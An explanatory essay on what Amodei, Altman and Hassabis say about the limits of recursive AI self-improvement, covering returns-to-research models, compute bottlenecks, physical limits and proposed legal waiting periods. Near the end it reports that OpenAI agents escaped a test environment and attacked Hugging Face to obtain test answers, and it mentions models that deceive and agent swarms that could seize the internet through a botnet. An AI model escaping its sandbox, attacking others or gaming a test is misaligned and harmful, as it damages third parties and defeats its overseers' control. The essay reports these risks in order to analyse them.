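# What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis say about the limits of recursive self-improvement

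## What recursive self-improvement is and what could limit it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea dates from about 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

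Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have all led frontier AI companies, and all three have said publicly how far this process could go and what would hold it back. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, and Altman is chief executive of OpenAI. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He and Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and Alphabet, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

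Writers use the term RSI inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. In the sense used here, RSI already happens. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, found algorithmic changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the stage reached by late 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (Scientific American, *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).

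Full RSI is the stronger case, in which AI designs and trains its successor without needing people. In Anthropic's 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" only for this case, and they wrote that Anthropic had not reached it. "Closing the loop" means reaching the point where no step of AI development needs a person.

A software-only intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Full RSI might not cause one, because new ideas can keep getting harder to find even when an AI does all the research.

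### When improvement speeds up

Better software does research faster, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to take more effort. A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose that the stock of chips never grows, that AI does all the research, and that software of twice the quality gets through twice as much research per month on the same chips. Suppose also that each time the total research effort so far doubles, software quality doubles r times. Economists call r the returns to research and development. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 if doubling the input doubles the output, and 2 if it quadruples the output.

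To double quality, the AI has to multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The software doing the work is also twice as good as it was for the previous doubling, so it works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two go as follows.

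| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | about 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The tenth doubling takes about 16 days when r is 2, but 512 years when r is 0.5. In the slow case, AI is still improving itself with no human help, as Good imagined, but there is no explosion. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because an explosion requires r to be above 1, and whether it is above 1 is an empirical question that can't be settled by reasoning about machines designing machines.

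Nobody knows r well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability) by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which puts r at 1, the dividing line. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first and broadest stage of training at frontier scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole of model development. If research effort still triples, r would be about 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Ho and Whitfill's complaint that work on this question has relied on "flawed data and models" seems fair.

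Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops another large assumption, that AI does all the research. Models that count research in a single unit imply that some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so he tracks two quantities: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. But an explosion can begin while people still do some of the tasks, as long as their share is shrinking.

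Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate the returns on capability at 3.45 and the returns on efficiency at 1.07. Both must exceed 1. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model, a value of 1.07 would shorten a 12-month doubling only to about 11.5 months, while 0.45 would lengthen it to 28 months and 2.52 would shorten it to 8. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the inputs, especially the speed of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

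Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself with people still in it. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from a survey of Anthropic's staff puts the increase at about 9%. The survey answers are probably too high, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the figure for the latest models may well be closer to 15%.

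### What the simple model leaves out

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. The simple model of recursive self-improvement leaves this out. If chips are scarce, a million AIs doing research would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine empirically whether clever design can make up for a shortage of experiments. They gathered wages, headcounts and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each firm's mix of chips and staff shifted as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their aim was to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can stand in for computing power, while one below 1 means that more of either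 is of little use without more of the other.

They got opposite answers from two measures. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. When they counted the experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because chips became cheaper while frontier models grew, so the price of a unit of computing power fell but the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. The data are too limited to show which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing stayed at a third of training computing in every firm and every year. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for the need for experiments, and with chips still fixed, including it could only lower the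 figure.

The simple model also puts no ceiling on quality. At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that quality becomes infinite after about 41 months, which cannot happen. Some ceilings are easy to see. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using a chip at 50% efficiency can only ever get twice as good. They also expect progress to come in spurts. AI might rapidly improve one part of the training process, then stall because a part it cannot improve now accounts for nearly all the cost. So r could be above 1 for a while and then drop, and a short burst of acceleration would be weak evidence that a long one will follow.

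In reality, the number of chips can also grow, because better AI earns its maker more money to buy them. Investment can therefore speed up AI progress even where progress from software alone would slow down, but only as fast as people can build factories, data centres and power plants.

### Three kinds of limit

People can also limit AI's self-improvement for as long as some step of the work needs them. They can become a bottleneck, which is an input whose scarcity sets the pace no matter how much intelligence is available. Favaro and Clark report that as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code, the people reviewing it could not keep up.

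The harder case is research judgement, which means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. Favaro and Clark accept that people are still better at this and that today's training methods may never supply it. But they argue that breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Salvaggio is unpersuaded, and cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents did badly, and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. They had no score to aim at, whereas Claude outdid skilled researchers in Anthropic's own tests, where people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance. How much AI research Claude can do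 well therefore depends a good deal on how much of it can be scored in this way.

Separate limits apply to AI's effects in the physical world, and they would remain even if research inside the laboratory accelerated without end. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole. If waiting to see how patients respond takes up a tenth of a drug's development time, no amount of intelligence applied to the rest can make development more than ten times faster. Favaro and Clark's examples of things that do not speed up are a drug's effects over decades of use and elections, which are held on a constitutional schedule.

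Cunningham and colleagues add another reason why progress in the laboratory might not carry over to the wider economy. The skills that improve algorithms may not be the skills that most of the economy needs. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, and AI learns well on tasks that can be checked quickly. An acceleration could therefore stay "narrow", with AI solving old problems in mathematics but improving slowly at messier kinds of work. It could also spread to other work, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

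People could also choose to limit self-improvement. Favaro and Clark think that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and they would like the world to have the option of a pause. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, because several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause alone immediately, but they think that would mainly change who is in front. People also impose limits for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and fewer data centres mean fewer chips for research.

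These limits are easy to confuse. Slow drug trials are not evidence that AI research will slow down, and trials could stay slow even if r is above 1. There would still be a case for a deliberate limit if r were below 1, because companies can keep adding chips and AI can become dangerous even at a steady pace.

### Weighing what the three say

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis know things about their companies' work that outsiders do not, but they also have a financial interest in what the public believes about it. Anthropic, for example, planned to list its shares in November 2026 and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

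These kinds of evidence can show different things. An essay gives reasons, which a reader can check for gaps without access to the author's company. An interview gives a judgement, often a date or a probability, with little of the reasoning behind it. The judgement may draw on private knowledge, but a listener can't tell how much. Company records give measurements, which are harder to dismiss, but the company chooses what to measure and publish. Anthropic, for example, reports how much code its engineers merge, but concedes that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

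An outside assessment can check such measurements only as far as the company allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check them against that evidence.

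## The arguments in Amodei's and Altman's essays

Amodei published his essay in October 2024, and Altman published his in June 2025. Both expect AI to speed up research enormously and to help build better AI. They differ over how much the physical world will slow progress.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

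### What would slow down a country of geniuses

Amodei rejects the extreme view that a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world within seconds or days by repeatedly improving itself, because making hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the person in charge is. He finds the opposite extreme just as implausible, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that such an AI would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse data.

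To work out what lies between these extremes, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done if you add intelligence and change nothing else, and lists five things that could limit them.

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. A cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum development time.
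- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
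- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around many limits other than physical laws, which are absolute. An AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. It might also help build a bigger particle accelerator or improve the clinical trial system. He therefore expects bottlenecks to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time.

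### Why he expects biology to go ten times faster

Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, thinks powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

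Amodei infers from the history of such discoveries that a shortage of talent held them back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unpromising at the start, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

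This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets a better laboratory for the next, so repeated success may not reflect skill alone. The use of CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, and a list of ideas that worked leaves out the ones that looked just as good and failed. Even if major discoveries came ten times as fast, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast if they account for half of it and the other half continues at its old pace. Amodei gets to ten by claiming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, and that AI would also do nearly everything else biologists do.

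Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. His reason is that discoveries depend on successive rounds of experiments, which take time. If a discovery needs five rounds and each takes six months, nobody can make it in under two and a half years, but any number of such discoveries can be under way at once. Progress would therefore start slowly and become very fast when the first results came in.

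Clinical trials also add delay. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If a very effective drug took about a year, and many drugs went through trials at the same time, his forecast could still hold. Ageing is a harder case, because although he thinks AI could help to double the human lifespan, he concedes that people might not know within the ten years that it had succeeded.

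### Footnote 10

Amodei's forecast for biology assumes AI at the level he defines. He discusses AI that improves itself only in footnote 10, where he writes that people will probably use powerful AI to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He still expects that "AI will continue to get smarter quickly", but writes that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect, and that these factors matter most to "the speed of scientific progress outside AI".

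Amodei expects the effects of self-improvement on the world to level off while self-improvement itself continues. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor, which fits this reading.

But he gives no argument in the footnote that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, and his own list contains reasons to doubt it. AI research needs hardware, data and experiments, and he notes in another footnote that the physical world limits how fast an AI can learn. "Quickly" could also mean either steady or accelerating progress, so the footnote leaves open whether r, the returns to research in the simple model, is above 1.

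### When more intelligence stops helping

Amodei does not put his decreasing returns into mathematics. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, offer a way to do so with a standard formula from economics. They split production into physical capacity, P, and intelligence, I. A car factory, for instance, needs machines and something to control them. Smarter control can reduce scrap, but it can't push the machines past their mechanical limits. Their formula is:

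output = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical capacity, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. For example, if τ is 0.5 and ρ is −1, output is 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/P).

| Intelligence (I) | Output when P = 1 | Output when P = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.62 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.83 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 6 |

With physical capacity fixed at 1, the first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 82% to output, and the next adds only 9%. However much intelligence grows, output never quite doubles, which is the situation Amodei describes in footnote 10. But if intelligence helps raise physical capacity to 3, the ceiling on output rises to 6. The major discoveries in biology that Amodei discusses work this way, because a better microscope or gene editor lets a laboratory learn more from each month of experiments.

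Raising physical capacity usually takes a long time. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, physical capacity would take about 33 years to triple. To triple in ten years, it would have to grow by 11.6% a year.

The ceiling exists only if ρ is negative, which means that each input is of limited use without the other. If ρ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in intelligence would raise output about 30-fold, and output would have no upper limit. Kording and Marinescu suggest that much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts is about the value of ρ. They take their negative value from research on how well machines replace workers in manufacturing, which is only a rough guide to how well intelligence can replace machines.

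They also point to signs that returns to intelligence are already falling. Research productivity has declined as the number of researchers has grown. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, despite enormous gains in computing. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. None of this tests the case Amodei has in mind, because those chatbots were far weaker than powerful AI, and research productivity may be falling because ideas are getting harder to find, whatever equipment laboratories have. Patents in computers and electronics are an exception that fits his footnote better. They have become more innovative since the 1980s, so returns may hold up longer when intelligence goes into improving computers.

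### Could a smarter AI get around the bottlenecks?

On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, the research analyst Lukas Finnveden replied to footnote 10. He accepts that there may be some hard limits. But for most of Amodei's bottlenecks, he does not see how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or got around. He argues that AIs could put many times more thought into the problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic.

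Amodei does not need that much confidence, because he already expects intelligence to get around many bottlenecks and his forecast requires only that this takes time. For example, someone has to build the bigger accelerator, and researchers would have to check a substitute for animal experiments against real animal experiments, which would be no faster than before.

Finnveden's objection is stronger against the size of the speed-up. If AI keeps getting smarter quickly, as Amodei says it will, for most of the decade it will be well beyond the level he defines, and he never estimates how much sooner such an AI would find the workarounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a similar point in *AI #86* (2024), saying he would be very surprised if AI stayed at that level for five years or more. He also thinks biology could advance faster than Amodei predicts, because a very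 rich society could run many experiments in parallel and design new ones that avoid today's ethical and regulatory restrictions.

The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on another LessWrong post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. One commenter noted that people differ greatly in ability even though every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, and inferred that the point of diminishing returns must be far off. Others answered that some facts have to come from observation, since even an AI that could deduce biology from physics would first need to know what a dog is. The first commenter agreed, but doubted that it would need anywhere near as many experiments as people do. How many experiments an AI would need is a better question than whether it would need any, because an AI that learned ten times as much from each experiment would make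 its laboratory more productive without building anything.

Amodei's speed limit may partly reflect the pace he prefers, not only the pace he thinks is possible. He writes in footnote 2 that a tame future is good for society, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that people could absorb without extreme turbulence. He also expects an aligned AI, one with the goals people intend it to have, to refuse to break laws or disrupt society. These are reasons to go slowly even where AI could go faster, but he doesn't separate them from his estimate of what is possible. He also doesn't propose in the essay that anyone enforce such a pace.

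### Altman's loops

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "the takeoff has started". He reasons that the AI tools people have already built will help them make further discoveries and create better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguishes it from an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". The word "larval" implies that the current process will develop into full recursive self-improvement, but Altman gives no argument that it will.

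Altman also describes two loops outside the laboratory. In one, AI creates economic value, which pays for more infrastructure to run more powerful AI. In the other, robots could build more robots. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive lorries and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre production becomes automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity.

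Altman says intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then "theoretically have anything else". Amodei lists limits that this argument leaves out. For example, cheap electricity would not make cells divide faster or shorten a trial of a drug meant to slow ageing.

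### How gentle would it be?

Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. The first would be ten times the normal pace, which is also Amodei's figure for biology, and the second would be 120 times. Altman is mainly talking about AI research, and he presents the idea as a hypothetical, without giving a probability. He still expects living through the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable", because exponential progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

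Change can follow a smooth curve and still be very disruptive. On an exponential curve, the doubling time is constant, so each year brings the same proportional change, and people might get used to that. But Altman's loops, if they worked as he hopes, could produce a curve that is also smooth but on which each doubling takes less time than the last, as happens in the simple model when r is above 1.

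Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), does not understand how anyone can expect robots within a few years and superintelligence by 2035 and still picture people doing mostly what they do now. He considers Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will love their families and swim in lakes a low bar, since people did both in 1000 BCE. He also rejects Altman's appeal to the Industrial Revolution, after which people found new jobs, because this time AI could do the new jobs too. He compares this to chess, where a person and a computer together could briefly beat a computer alone, until the person stopped adding anything.

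This is a little unfair to Altman, who also writes that the 2030s will probably be "wildly different" from any earlier time and that whole classes of jobs will disappear. But Mowshowitz is right about the main point. Even if AI did a decade of research in a month, the transition could be gentle if factories, hospitals and governments took years to use the results. The robots Altman describes would remove much of that delay, and he relies on people adapting to keep the change manageable. He does not suggest slowing down to give them time. He proposes solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably pursues what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz objects that Altman says nothing about how to solve alignment.

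Altman's forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that can figure out "novel insights" has come true. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, such as growing cells, so this result is little evidence of how quickly AI will make discoveries that depend on them. Altman's forecast that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world can't be checked yet.

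### Where the essays differ

Amodei treats physical bottlenecks as the main constraint on AI's effects, while Altman expects automation to ease them. In terms of the saturation model, Altman expects physical capacity to grow along with intelligence, which would keep raising the maximum possible output.

Past prices give Altman's robot loop little support. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The price halved roughly every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. By contrast, the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. These figures can't rule out the loop, because it would begin only after people had built the first million humanoid robots, and no robots have yet run a whole supply chain.

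Amodei also allows for automation, since powerful AI as he defines it can control robots and might even design its own. But robots increase capacity more easily than they reduce delays. A million robots could tend a million cell cultures at once, but each culture would still take as long to grow.

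## Hassabis's interviews and what all three said in 2026

Hassabis has mostly given his views on self-improvement in interviews, where he has less space to develop an argument than Amodei and Altman had in their essays. In January 2026, while he was still running Google DeepMind, he discussed the subject with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

### Could the loop close?

At Davos, Amodei emphasised closing the loop, in which AI would write the code, then do the research, and so speed up the next generation of models. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, within one or two years. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. According to *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), a summary of the discussion, Hassabis said of the loop that he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics,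 but he thought it unknown whether it could close fully without a person in it.

He gave several reasons. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but a predicted chemical compound may need a laboratory test. Today's models may also lack necessary abilities, such as continual learning (learning from experience after training ends) and a world model (an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict what an action will do). Models can solve problems people give them, but Hassabis had not seen them come up with new hypotheses and theories, which he called "the highest level of scientific creativity". He also thinks AGI should include robots, and that hardware would limit how fast self-improvement can go.

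Only some of these reasons apply to AI research. Slow experiments delay discoveries in chemistry, but an AI that writes code and trains models doesn't have to wait for them. The point about robots depends on how Hassabis defines AGI, because software could design its successor without handling physical objects. The missing abilities are a more direct obstacle, because if AI can't form new hypotheses, people will have to keep choosing the direction of research and the self-improvement loop won't close. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 is little evidence that AI can form new hypotheses, since Erdős had asked the question 80 years earlier.

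But a loop that stays open can still speed up, as Tadepalli's model shows. The obstacle might also be temporary. Hassabis said that if self-improvement alone could not produce the missing abilities, researchers would need to make breakthroughs on them, and the loop might close if they succeeded.

Hassabis's work shows that AI can sometimes reduce the need for experiments. In June he spoke at Stanford about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and McDowell (2026) published the transcript. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures, and most people thought AI would need another 10 or 20 years before it had enough data and the right algorithms. AlphaFold succeeded with the existing data and predicted about 200 million structures. But it could not have learned to do this without those decades of slow experiments, and the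 problem had a clear objective.

A protein's structure is also only one step towards a drug. In a November interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, Hassabis said researchers still have to work out how molecules interact, whether a drug is toxic and whether it works, according to 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary.

### From "premature" to "foothills"

In January, Hassabis called talk of the singularity premature. The term usually means the point at which AI changes the world faster than people can follow. But in May he told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". In June he said at Stanford that people would realize this in ten years.

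This was mostly a change of wording. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* a week after the conference, he said that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and that he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 was possible. His foothills metaphor was also consistent with saying that the singularity was near but had not arrived. His view did shift a little, because he had become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

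His description of self-improvement hardly changed either. He told Axios that labs had reached "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. He had expected this part of the loop to work when he spoke at Davos. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, has since credited RSI with Google DeepMind's latest gains, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*.

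In the November interview, Hassabis was more concerned with what would happen if the loop did close. Sina (新浪网) reports that he worried a closed loop without human review could move too fast to control and produce an intelligence that people struggle to understand. For now, he wants developers to focus on building tools that people can correct and stop. He is arguing for a limit that developers would choose, whether or not the natural limits he described in January turn out to be real. He had already said at Davos that he would prefer "a slightly slower pace", but that it would need international coordination, which he thought current geopolitics made extremely difficult.

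### Faster since the summer

Amodei's statements changed more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he wrote that AI might be one or two years from autonomously building its successor. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was writing that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He warned that this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. As evidence, he cited what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their own work.

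One of those publications was *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese report on the essay, he wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected the current pace of progress to continue up to RSI. Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes him to mean within a few years. Pachocki must mean a strong form of RSI, since he puts it in the future, while Amodei wrote in the same month that RSI was already starting across the industry.

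Pachocki's forecast is about natural limits. If he is right, neither a shortage of chips nor the gaps Hassabis sees in AI's abilities will stop progress before AI can largely improve itself. He is more confident than Hassabis was in January, and he had seen eight more months of results. But only OpenAI can see all the evidence he relies on, and his forecast doesn't cover whether progress would speed up or slow down after RSI.

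Pachocki also thinks the arrival of RSI is partly a choice. Mowshowitz paraphrases him as saying that developers can steer progress and have so far largely steered it towards RSI. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown.

### Has Amodei changed his mind since footnote 10?

In footnote 10, Amodei played down the effect of using AI to build better AI. Two years later, in September 2026, it was one of his main reasons for wanting to slow down. The two statements are compatible because the footnote is about how much a smarter AI would change the world, while the later statement is about how fast AI improves.

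His forecast for medicine suggests that he still believes in the bottlenecks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written after the acceleration he describes, he said AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, the same span he gave for biology in 2024. If he thought faster progress in AI would translate directly into faster progress in medicine, he would presumably have given a shorter one.

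Altman has moved closer to Amodei on this point. In a podcast released on December 6, he said he expected big progress in biology and medicine, but admitted that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is limited (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In "The Gentle Singularity" he had written as if abundant intelligence and energy would be nearly enough. He remains very optimistic about what AI will invent, and mentioned nanobots and space elevators as possibilities.

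The bottlenecks in Amodei's 2024 essay would slow cures much more than they would slow harm. A drug has to work in a human body and must wait for cells to grow and regulators to approve it, but a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment earlier in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

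Amodei also draws a different conclusion from the slowness of institutions than he did in 2024, when he listed it among the things that would delay AI's benefits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments that slow may not be able to respond to AI in time, which is a reason to slow AI down. So his real change of mind is about the limits people choose to impose, since in 2026 he asked for a law, which he had not done in 2024.

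### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

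In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full RSI. He described RSI as a wide range of activities, from using AI to write code that filters data, which AI companies have done for years and is fairly harmless, to full RSI. He wrote that AI was not yet capable of full RSI but might be soon, and that any company that let it happen would be acting dangerously.

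He suggests drawing a line between these extremes with a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Until it ended, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

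Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. The simple model of self-improvement shows why the comparison fits. Suppose that r, the returns to research, is 2, that each doubling of software quality requires one new model, and that all research stops during the wait. If the first doubling would take a year without the wait, the times are as follows.

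| Waiting period | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 days | 91 days | 16 days |
| 14 days | 379 days | 105 days | 30 days |
| 60 days | 425 days | 151 days | 76 days |

A 60-day wait would make the first doubling take only 16% longer, but the tenth would take almost five times as long as it would without the wait. Quality could not double more than about six times a year, however fast the research became. The rule would therefore have little effect while progress was slow and the most effect during an explosion.

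In practice, though, research would not stop, because a company could keep using its previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both are far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. He has some defence, because he offers 60 to 90 days as a starting point and lists pacing the frontier as a separate principle. But by this estimate, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would achieve very little.

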